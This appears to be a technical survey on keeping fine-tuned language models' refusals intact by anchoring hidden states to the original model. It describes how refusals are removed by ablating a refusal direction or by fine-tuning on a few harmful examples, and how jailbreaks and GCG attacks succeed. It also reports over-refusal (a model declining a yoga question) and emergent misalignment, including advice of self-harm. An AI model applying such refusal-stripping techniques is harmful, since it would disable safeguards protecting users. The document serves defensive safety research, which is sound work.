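# Anchoring fine-tuned language models to their original activations to preserve or restore refusals and honesty

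## Hidden states, refusal and what an anchor does

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, such as a hospital's clinical notes. Developers usually start from a model that has been trained to refuse harmful requests and often also to admit when it does not know an answer. Fine-tuning can weaken both behaviors. Harmful fine-tuning, on data that include examples of compliance with dangerous requests, does so most directly, but benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful examples, can do it too. Asif and Amiri (2026) describe in *RefusalGuard* how a model can be safe at release and lose that safety during a customer's routine customization.

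One family of remedies uses the original model as the standard, meaning the safety-trained model as it was before the fine-tuning in question. An anchor is a penalty or correction that keeps some quantity in the fine-tuned model near its value in the original, and an activation anchor does this for the model's internal states. This approach is attractive because the original model supplies the target, so nobody has to spell out what good behavior is. However, the original model also lacks whatever the developer wanted to add through fine-tuning.

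### From weights to words

A language model computes with vectors, and its weights are the numbers, arranged in matrices, that fix the computation. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. For large models this takes a great deal of memory, so many developers use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix $W_0$ and training only a small addition to it:

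$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and switching off the addition later restores that model.

Training only a small number of parameters is not a safety measure, though. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. Matrices large enough to learn a customer's task may well be large enough to weaken the model's refusals too.

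To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and leaving out some details of scaling, each layer does two things:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

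The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP, a small neural network, then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, or activation, of token $i$ at layer $l$.

Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total, which is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the vector can carry different kinds of information along different directions. It therefore makes sense to look for refusal as a direction, and to consider keeping the vector fixed along that direction while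 the rest of it changes.

After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, write the score of a candidate token $t$ as

$$\text{Score}(t) = h_{\text{final}}^{\top} w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a fixed vector belonging to that token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A refusal begins when the tokens of a phrase such as "I cannot" outscore the tokens that would open an answer.

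Fine-tuning changes behavior only through the hidden states. New weights produce new hidden states, and new final states produce new probabilities. Drift is the change that fine-tuning causes in the hidden states or in the refusal direction, and researchers have measured it in several models. LoRA does not prevent drift, because it freezes $W_0$ but the model computes its hidden states with $W_0 + BA$, which changes as $B$ and $A$ are trained.

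### The refusal direction

If refusal left no recognizable trace in the hidden states, an activation anchor would have to hold everything or nothing. The best-known evidence for a trace comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and ran each on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to respond, and subtracted one average from the other:

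$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}(p)$$

This difference-in-means gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. For each model, the team kept the candidate that did best on separate validation prompts, meaning that it suppressed refusals when removed, caused them when added, and had little other effect. That vector is the refusal direction, and $\hat{r}$ is its unit-length version.

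Removing the direction means subtracting from every hidden state however much of it lies along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Arditi and colleagues did this at all layers and all tokens while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of these requests without the intervention, but refused fewer and gave unsafe answers with it. Adding $r$ at a single layer made the models refuse more often when given 100 harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Adding a chosen vector to hidden states to change behavior is called steering.

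The team also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, then measured the attack success rate. This is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse, or answers harmfully, depending on the study's judge. On 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the rate for Qwen 7B was 79.2%, against 7.0% for the unedited model. Llama-2 7B reached only 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but 79.9% without it. The edit hardly changed general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 points.

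TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was the exception, with all five of those models losing between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The effect is small, but it suggests that refusal and truthfulness are not entirely separate inside these models.

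Researchers know more about what the direction does than about what it represents. The forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which preceded the paper, made no claim about what the direction represents and allowed that it might stand for "harm" or "danger". Comparing harmful and harmless prompts cannot settle the question, because recognizing harm and deciding to refuse nearly always occur together in a safety-trained model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two. Steering along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. The same study found that training models to accept harmful instructions barely altered that internal judgment.

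So anchoring the wrong one of these two directions could preserve something that fine-tuning wouldn't have changed anyway. One precaution is to sort prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds a direction by contrasting refused with non-refused prompts, and checks it by adding and removing it in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### More than one direction

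Later work kept the central finding and complicated it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not average hidden states. They used gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization that also trains models, to search directly for directions with the right effects. They found whole cones of them: sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every mixture

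$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

also controls refusal (leaving out the mixture in which every $\lambda_i$ is zero). Cones of up to five dimensions turned up in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

Perpendicular directions were not independent. When the researchers removed one from Gemma 2 2B, the other also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They then searched for directions where removing one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, and still found several. Removing four or more of these together from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction.

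Some refusal directions matter more than others. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranks five by importance and finds that removing them works much less well if the top one is left in place. Steering Qwen 3 8B along the second direction caused some refusals but soon turned the output into garbage, and steering along the other three had little or no effect. The arrangement also depends on how a model was trained. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make the removal attack less effective.

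The most relevant result for honesty comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance. Some were safety refusals, and others were responses to requests that lack necessary information or exceed the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones (over-refusal).

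Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. This showed that the directions have different effects. An anchor that holds only the safety direction might therefore protect "I can't help with that" but not "I don't have enough information to answer".

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that the direction for over-refusal differs from the one for harmful requests, and that over-refusal spreads over more dimensions. When researchers need more than one direction, they use a refusal subspace, a small set of directions that together represent refusal.

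### Three kinds of anchor

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower a task loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the answers in the training data. An anchor used during training adds a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{anchor}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the anchor. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the hidden state that the model being trained computes for an input $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the state that the original model computes for the same input. The anchor inputs are the prompts or texts on which these two states are compared.

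A whole-state anchor penalizes the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over the anchor inputs $X$:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Lu and colleagues use this form. A close relative, LDIFS, came from work on image models. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), LDIFS kept internal features closer to the original than any rival method did. It also moved the weights further than a method that penalized weight changes directly, so internal states can stay similar without the weights staying similar.

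A projection anchor compares only the parts of the two states that lie in chosen directions. Put $k$ perpendicular unit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $B$ (unrelated to the $B$ in LoRA). The matrix $P = BB^{\top}$ then picks out the part of any state that lies in their subspace, and the state splits cleanly into $h = Ph + (I-P)h$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The penalty applies to the first part:

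$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert P\,(h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)) \rVert^2$$

Asif and Amiri use a version of this with a refusal subspace. They train small edits to the hidden states instead of new weights, so their penalty compares each state before and after its edit. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single direction, which reduces the comparison to one number per token and layer, $|\hat{r}^{\top}h_\theta - \hat{r}^{\top}h_0|$.

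A KL penalty ignores hidden states and compares outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_0) = \sum_t p_\theta(t)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(t)}{p_0(t)}$$

Here $p_\theta(t)$ and $p_0(t)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to next token $t$. The divergence is zero when the models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, test both this penalty and LDIFS. They note that LoRA removes the need to keep a second copy of the model in memory, because a second pass with the LoRA addition switched off gives the original model's output.

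### A two-number example

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the first for refusal and the second for something the task needs. On a harmful prompt, the original model computes $(4, 1)$. After fine-tuning, the same prompt produces $(1, 3)$. The task coordinate has grown, as the developer wanted, but the refusal coordinate has fallen from 4 to 1.

The whole-state penalty is $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$, and it reaches zero only when the state returns to $(4, 1)$, which restores refusal but erases the task change. The projection penalty counts only the first coordinate, so it is $3^2 = 9$ and reaches zero at $(4, 3)$, which restores refusal and keeps the task change. A KL penalty would penalize changes in the second coordinate only if they altered the next-token probabilities.

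In real training the anchor competes with the task. If the task pulls the state toward $(1, 3)$ with a penalty of the same squared form, a whole-state anchor of strength 1 settles halfway, at $(2.5, 2)$, and one of strength 9 settles at $(3.7, 1.2)$. A projection anchor of strength 9 settles at $(3.7, 3)$. This example favors the projection anchor because refusal and the task have separate coordinates. When the two overlap, protecting one means losing some of the other.

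### The choices behind an anchor

Every anchor requires four choices: which inputs to compare the models on, which layer to compare them at, which directions to constrain, and how strongly to constrain them. Published methods differ on all four.

| Method | Inputs | Layers and tokens | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 8 harmful prompts | last layer, last token | whole state |
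| Kaczér and colleagues, LDIFS | fine-tuning data | every fifth layer, all tokens | whole state |
| Kaczér and colleagues, KL | fine-tuning data | model output | next-token probabilities |
| Du and colleagues | fine-tuning data | every layer, answer tokens | one refusal direction |
| Asif and Amiri | fine-tuning data | edited layers and tokens | refusal subspace |

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the anchor's formula. Anchoring the whole state seems the least selective of these methods, but Lu and colleagues do it only on harmful prompts, where a developer rarely wants any change, and leave states on ordinary prompts free. An anchor on the fine-tuning data constrains the model on the same texts where the developer does want it to change. It also relies on its effect spreading to harmful prompts that the data may not contain. Such spreading occurs in image models, where LDIFS, applied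 only to satellite photographs, also preserved features on several unrelated image collections.

Choosing which layer to anchor involves a similar guess. Anchoring the last layer constrains the vector that directly sets the token scores, while anchoring earlier layers constrains the computation that leads to it.

Anchor strengths cannot be compared across methods because they multiply different quantities. Lu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50, which multiplies an average of squared distances over eight prompts. Du and colleagues found 0.1 or 0.2 suitable and saw task performance suffer at 1 or 2. These values multiply a sum of unsquared distances over every layer and answer token.

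### Preventing a loss and repairing one

The penalties above act during training and require control of the training run. That suits a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data. Someone who already has a fine-tuned model can apply a correction instead. In its simplest form, this replaces the drifted component with the original one:

$$h' = h_\theta + P\,(h_0 - h_\theta)$$

In the example, it turns $(1, 3)$ into $(4, 3)$. It requires $h_0$, so the user must either run the original model alongside the fine-tuned one or store a substitute for the original model's states.

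Kaczér and colleagues argue for preventing emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In one case, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Steering can suppress such behavior after training, but the misaligned model already exists by then.

Repair also raises a technical problem that prevention largely avoids. With a penalty, all the trainable weights adapt to one another during fine-tuning while the anchor is applied. A correction made afterwards gives the later layers a state they were not trained on. For the harmful prompt, the original model computed $(4, 1)$ and the fine-tuned model computed $(1, 3)$. The corrected state is $(4, 3)$, which neither model computed, and only an experiment can show how the remaining layers will respond to it.

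## What fine-tuning changes in behavior and hidden states

### Refusals after harmless training

Much of the concern about benign fine-tuning goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Training on ten explicitly harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had a similar effect on both models. Refusals also weakened, though less, after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers.

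Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for why fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusals. New training may overwrite what the model learned in safety training (catastrophic forgetting), in which case the model would lose the ability to refuse. Alternatively, training a model to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse, so that it keeps the ability but uses it less often.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, repeated the benign experiment on newer models. They trained each model with LoRA for one pass through the data and averaged its refusal rate over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points. A dash marks a combination the study did not include.

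| Model | Original refusal rate | Math | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to attribute to chance. The subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how far refusals fall. Fine-tuning on code removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals but almost none of Qwen3 4B's.

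Measured refusal rates also depend on the benchmark. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard collection. Studies can also disagree about the same model and dataset. Asif and Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured attack success rates of 34 to 39% on three benchmarks. Seth and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K, but its refusal rate fell by only 2.8 points. Differences in training settings and test prompts may explain the gap, but nobody has shown which.

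Some of the largest losses come from longer training and harder prompts. Du and colleagues trained for ten epochs on a mixture of 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. The average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama-2 7B, from 6% to 71% in Llama-3 8B and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2 7B. Four of their six test sets use jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama-2's harmful score rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on the plain requests from AdvBench and from 1.05 to 4.49 on one set of jailbreaks. So a fine-tuned model may look fairly safe when users ask directly but be far easier to jailbreak than before.

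Ordinary quality checks can miss a loss of refusals. In one of Seth and colleagues' case studies, a Llama 3.2 3B model was trained on 8,000 patient–doctor consultations. Its score on a medical exam benchmark fell from 52.5% to 50.6%, while its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87% to 57.5%. In another, a model trained on 1,035 loan decisions still refused 87.5% of general harmful requests, down from 91.5%, but it refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending. It cited protected attributes such as sex or religion in 96% of its answers to those prompts. The original model had refused only 8.3% of them and cited protected attributes in 67% of its answers, so fine-tuning made an existing weakness worse.

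### Models that other people have released

Experimenters' training recipes may not resemble those developers use. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available models: medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2 7B, and medical and financial versions of Gemma 2 9B. Four of the five answered at most 1% of plain harmful requests, and the financial Gemma answered 21%. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request, ranged from 31% to 66%.

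Here too, the fine-tuned models behave reasonably on direct requests but are weak under attack. The comparison doesn't include GCG scores for the original Llama-2 and Gemma 2, so it is unclear how much of the weakness came from fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues also cite an audit of released models by Khan and colleagues, which found that results varied across benchmarks even within one model family.

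A fair sample of released models is hard to assemble. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) starts from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. It evaluates nine from the Llama-3.2-1B lineage and five from the Qwen3-1.7B lineage, favoring well-documented ones and deliberately including some that their makers intended to be unsafe. Including these models makes sense for testing a repair, but an average over the group would overstate the damage from benign fine-tuning.

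### How far the refusal direction turns

The behavioral results leave open what has happened inside the models. Du and colleagues looked at the refusal direction itself. At several points during the ten epochs they computed it afresh from harmful and harmless prompts, and compared the result with the direction in the original model. Their measure at each layer is the cosine similarity

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_0 \cdot r_t}{\lVert r_0 \rVert \, \lVert r_t \rVert}$$

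where $r_0$ is the original direction and $r_t$ the direction at training checkpoint $t$. The lower the value, the further the direction has turned.

The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. Du and colleagues attribute this early drift to the high task loss at the start, which produces large weight updates. In the two Llama models, drift tended to grow with depth. In Qwen2, it was strongest in the middle layers but also strong in the deeper ones.

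Cosine ignores length, so the cosine between a direction before and after fine-tuning doesn't show by itself how much refusal a model has lost. Suppose that in the original model the average states for harmful and harmless prompts differ by $(4, 0)$, with refusal as the first coordinate. If fine-tuning changes the difference to $(3, 4)$, the cosine between the old and new differences falls to 0.6, but the refusal coordinate shrinks by only a quarter. Most of the turn comes from a new difference in the second coordinate. If fine-tuning changes the difference to $(1, 0)$ instead, the cosine stays at 1 even though the refusal coordinate loses three quarters of its size.

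### Measurements after ten harmful examples

Asif and Amiri measured strength as well as direction in a harsher setting. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten synthetic harmful examples and tracked its hidden states on harmful prompts. They compared these states with the original model's refusal subspace, which has matrix $B_0$ and projection $P = B_0B_0^{\top}$.

The magnitude $\lVert B_0^{\top}h \rVert$ is the length of the part of a hidden state $h$ that lies in this subspace. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the whole state and that part. Because $P$ is a projection, the formula simplifies:

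$$\text{Align} = \frac{h \cdot Ph}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert Ph \rVert} = \frac{\lVert Ph \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Alignment is the magnitude divided by the length of the whole state. If the magnitude fell but alignment did not, the whole state would have shrunk.

Subspace drift asks whether the refusal subspace has itself moved. Asif and Amiri extract a new subspace $B_t$ from the fine-tuned model and compute

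$$\text{Drift}(B_0, B_t) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t \rVert_*$$

Here $k$ is the number of directions, and the nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Drift is thus one minus the average cosine, and ranges from 0 for identical subspaces to 1 for perpendicular ones.

Let $\Delta h$ be, to a first approximation, the change that the next training step on the task loss would make to the hidden state of a harmful prompt. Interference is the share of this change's length that falls in the refusal subspace, $\lVert P\Delta h \rVert / \lVert \Delta h \rVert$. This score has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a step that strengthens refusal from one that weakens it.

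The table shows the values for training small edits to the hidden states with no penalty. LoRA training moved each value in the same direction as this training did.

| Measure | Original model | Checkpoint 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Magnitude, relative to original | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Subspace drift | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% |

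Alignment and magnitude both fell by just under a third, which implies that the refusal part of the state shrank while the length of the whole state hardly changed. The subspace also moved, with a drift of 0.31, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.69. About 40% of that drift had occurred by checkpoint 200, so the rapid early change that Du and colleagues saw in benign training also appears here.

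After fine-tuning, the remaining refusal activity was less evenly spread. Asif and Amiri split it into four coordinates, which were almost equally active in the original model. On an average prompt, the largest coordinate accounted for 31% of the total before training and 53% afterwards. They regard this as a sign of brittleness, since refusal then depends more heavily on one direction.

If the alignment score is based on the same four directions, its starting value of 0.91 means that these directions account for about 83% of the squared length of a 4,096-entry vector. That is a large share for directions that are supposed to be specific to refusal. The subspace may also contain features that have little to do with refusal, in which case some of the measured loss would reflect changes in those features.

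The two studies also differ on where drift is largest. Among the five layers that Asif and Amiri report, subspace drift peaked at layer 16 of 32 and was smaller at layers 20 and 24, whereas Du and colleagues found that drift in Llama models increased with depth. These results don't contradict each other, because the training data, the quantity measured and the exact models all differ, but a developer can't yet use them to choose which layer to anchor.

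### A weaker signal from earlier layers

Chhabra and colleagues traced where the refusal signal had weakened in one of the released models, the medical Llama-2. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through this model and the original chat model, and examined layer 13. Their main measure, the "write", is how much this layer adds to the residual stream along a refusal direction $r$. They average $r^{\top}Wx$ over harmful prompts for each output matrix $W$ with input $x$, then sum the averages for the layer's attention and MLP outputs.

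The write was roughly a quarter smaller in the medical model. Either of two things could cause this: the layer's own weights may have changed, or the layer may be receiving different inputs. With subscript 1 for the original model and 2 for the medical one, the difference splits exactly into these parts:

$$r^{\top}W_1x_1 - r^{\top}W_2x_2 = \underbrace{r^{\top}(W_1 - W_2)x_2}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{r^{\top}W_1(x_1 - x_2)}_{\text{changed inputs}}$$

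Chhabra and colleagues computed the first part and found that it accounted for almost none of the loss. The loss arises in earlier layers, which now send a weaker signal to layer 13.

They also measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate along a direction, using $d'$, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. Separation was lower in the medical model along the original model's refusal direction, the medical model's own, and a third direction that they estimated on one half of the prompts and scored on the other. Fine-tuning had reduced the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in general, with no special effect on the original refusal direction.

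Fine-tuning also moved the best place to read the refusal direction. In Llama-2, it moved from layer 14 at the last token of the prompt to layer 13, four tokens earlier, in the medical version. In the medical Gemma 2, it moved from layer 31 to layer 21. An anchor that holds one direction at one fixed position may therefore constrain activations at a position that the fine-tuned model relies on less.

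This medical Llama-2 still refused every plain harmful request in the test, even though its refusal signal was a quarter weaker. The simplest explanation is that a direct request may trigger far more refusal activity than the model needs to refuse, so a moderate loss doesn't change its behavior until an attack weakens the signal further.

Asif and Amiri's checkpoints fit this pattern, since similar amounts of drift raised attack success more once the model had less margin left. Up to checkpoint 100, subspace drift grew by 0.07 and attack success rose by 4 points. Over the last 300 steps, drift grew by another 0.06 and attack success rose by another 10 points.

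### Shifts that reach unrelated prompts

Most fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, so it is worth asking why training on them should change the model's states on such requests at all. Evidence on this comes from research on emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 32B models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice or insecure code. For every prompt they computed the shift in its hidden state,

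$$\Delta(x) = h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)$$

and asked how well the shifts on training prompts could account for those on test prompts about other things. The test sets were 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark and 1,414 questions of the kind that people commonly put to chatbots.

First they took the average training shift $\mu$ and the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ along which the training shifts varied most. Then they rebuilt each test shift from these ingredients alone:

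$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big\langle \Delta(x) - \mu,\; v_j \big\rangle\, v_j$$

With 128 directions, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the true shift was about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt. In this 5,120-dimensional space, 128 random directions would typically give about 0.16. Part of the match comes from $\mu$, a shift that training applies to prompts in general. Steering with $\mu$ alone moved the original model's states on test prompts closer to their fine-tuned values at layer 32, but not always at layer 64, the final layer.

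Test prompts tended to follow the training shifts more closely if their states in the original model already overlapped with those of the training prompts. At layer 32, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the test shifts could be rebuilt, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, the curve based on overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

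This result matters for choosing anchor inputs. If training shifts the hidden states of related prompts in similar ways, anchoring states on the training data may also hold them in place on harmful prompts absent from the data, and more reliably on prompts that resemble the data. However, the result comes from one model family trained with LoRA on deliberately bad answers. Zhang and colleagues also measured the whole shift, so the shifts could overlap heavily overall but still differ along the refusal direction.

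### Does drift cause the loss of refusals?

In each run, internal drift and unsafe behavior increased together. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because nearly any two things that change steadily during training will correlate. A direction for some unrelated topic might drift just as smoothly while attack success rises. Du and colleagues introduce the causal link as a guess, then test it by intervening.

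Asif and Amiri repeated the training with a penalty on movement inside the refusal subspace. As they raised the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.5, subspace drift and the attack success rate both fell in small steps, drift from 0.31 to 0.05 and attack success from 41% to 7%. Du and colleagues' penalty on the refusal projection also reduced both. These results are much better evidence that drift affects behavior than the correlation over checkpoints, because the researchers set the penalty themselves.

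Asif and Amiri's experiment leaves another explanation open. The training data are the harmful examples, so a penalty that just made them harder to learn would also lower attack success. The utility score, which dropped from 0.781 to 0.749, measures ordinary tasks and can't show whether the model learned the harmful ones. A more specific test would apply an equally strong penalty to directions that are just as active but unrelated to refusal. If attack success stayed high, the original reduction would clearly depend on the refusal subspace.

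Chhabra and colleagues also tested restoring the signal. When they edited layer 13 of the medical Llama-2 to write more along the original refusal direction, GCG's success rate fell from 31% to 4%. This doesn't prove that the missing quarter of the signal made the model vulnerable, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding a refusal direction makes even undamaged models refuse more. One could test this by removing the same quarter from the original model and checking whether it fails on the same attacks. Arditi and colleagues' experiments show that removing the whole direction makes models comply, but not what happens when only part of it is removed.

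Together, the interventions make it likely that drift in refusal-related states contributes to the loss of refusals, but they do not show that it is the only cause. They also do not show which aspect of the drift causes the loss, because a penalty on the subspace improves alignment, magnitude and subspace drift at the same time.

### Erased, or triggered less?

Most of the measurements suggest that fine-tuned models can still refuse but do so less readily. About two thirds of the refusal magnitude remained after training on harmful examples, and about three quarters of the write remained after medical training. In the medical Llama-2, the layers after layer 13 still turned a stronger signal into refusals, so fine-tuning probably had not destroyed the mechanism that produces them.

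Models also seem to recognize harm after fine-tuning. In Asif and Amiri's tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 69 to 75% of harmful requests after LoRA training on ten harmful examples, but its replies still scored about 0.89 out of 1 for showing awareness that the request was harmful or inappropriate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* likewise found that such training barely alters a model's judgment of harm.

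A weaker trigger can't explain everything, because the refusal subspace also rotated and became lopsided. Some of that rotation may be harmless, like the new second coordinate in the example above, which appeared without removing any refusal, but some may be damage that a stronger signal would not undo. The internal measurements cover only a few models, and nobody has made them on the worst case in the behavioral data, the Llama 3.2 3B model that refused only 13.6% of harmful requests after training on code.

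If the signal mostly fades on its way through the network, it will matter where a safeguard acts. Freezing the weights of layer 13 in the medical Llama-2 would have prevented almost none of this fading, since those weights did not cause it. A penalty on the hidden states at that layer could have worked, because training would then have adjusted the earlier layers to keep the signal strong.

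## Training experiments that hold whole states or outputs near the original

LDIFS anchors the model's whole state to the original on the same texts used for fine-tuning. It did well in image models but had almost no effect when Kaczér and colleagues tried it on language models. In their tests, a KL penalty on the same texts prevented most emergent misalignment.

### LDIFS in image models

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* introduced LDIFS ("$\ell_2$ distance in feature space") as a remedy for forgetting. Most of its experiments use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Fine-tuning CLIP on one narrow collection of images made it worse at recognizing other things. The researchers measured this using the network's features, which are the image model's counterpart of hidden states. Before and after fine-tuning, they froze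 the network, trained a linear classifier on its features for a different collection, and compared the accuracies.

Let $\phi_\theta^{(l)}(x)$ be the features that the model being trained computes for image $x$ at layer $l$, joined into one long vector, and $\phi_0^{(l)}(x)$ those of the original. LDIFS adds the distance between them to the task loss, averaged over the $N$ training images:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{\phi_\theta^{(l)}(x_i)}{\lVert \phi_\theta^{(l)}(x_i)\rVert} - \frac{\phi_0^{(l)}(x_i)}{\lVert \phi_0^{(l)}(x_i)\rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

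Dividing each vector by its length makes the distance depend only on direction. Each layer's term equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so it lies between 0 and 4. With the five layers used for CLIP, the total distance is at most 20 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$.

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP on photographs of house numbers lowered its average accuracy on eight other datasets by 11.1 points. A penalty on changes to the weights reduced the drop to 2.8 points, and LDIFS reduced it to 0.7. Accuracy on the house numbers was 97.0% with LDIFS and 97.3% without it. A version of LDIFS that anchored only the last layer, rather than several, preserved much less.

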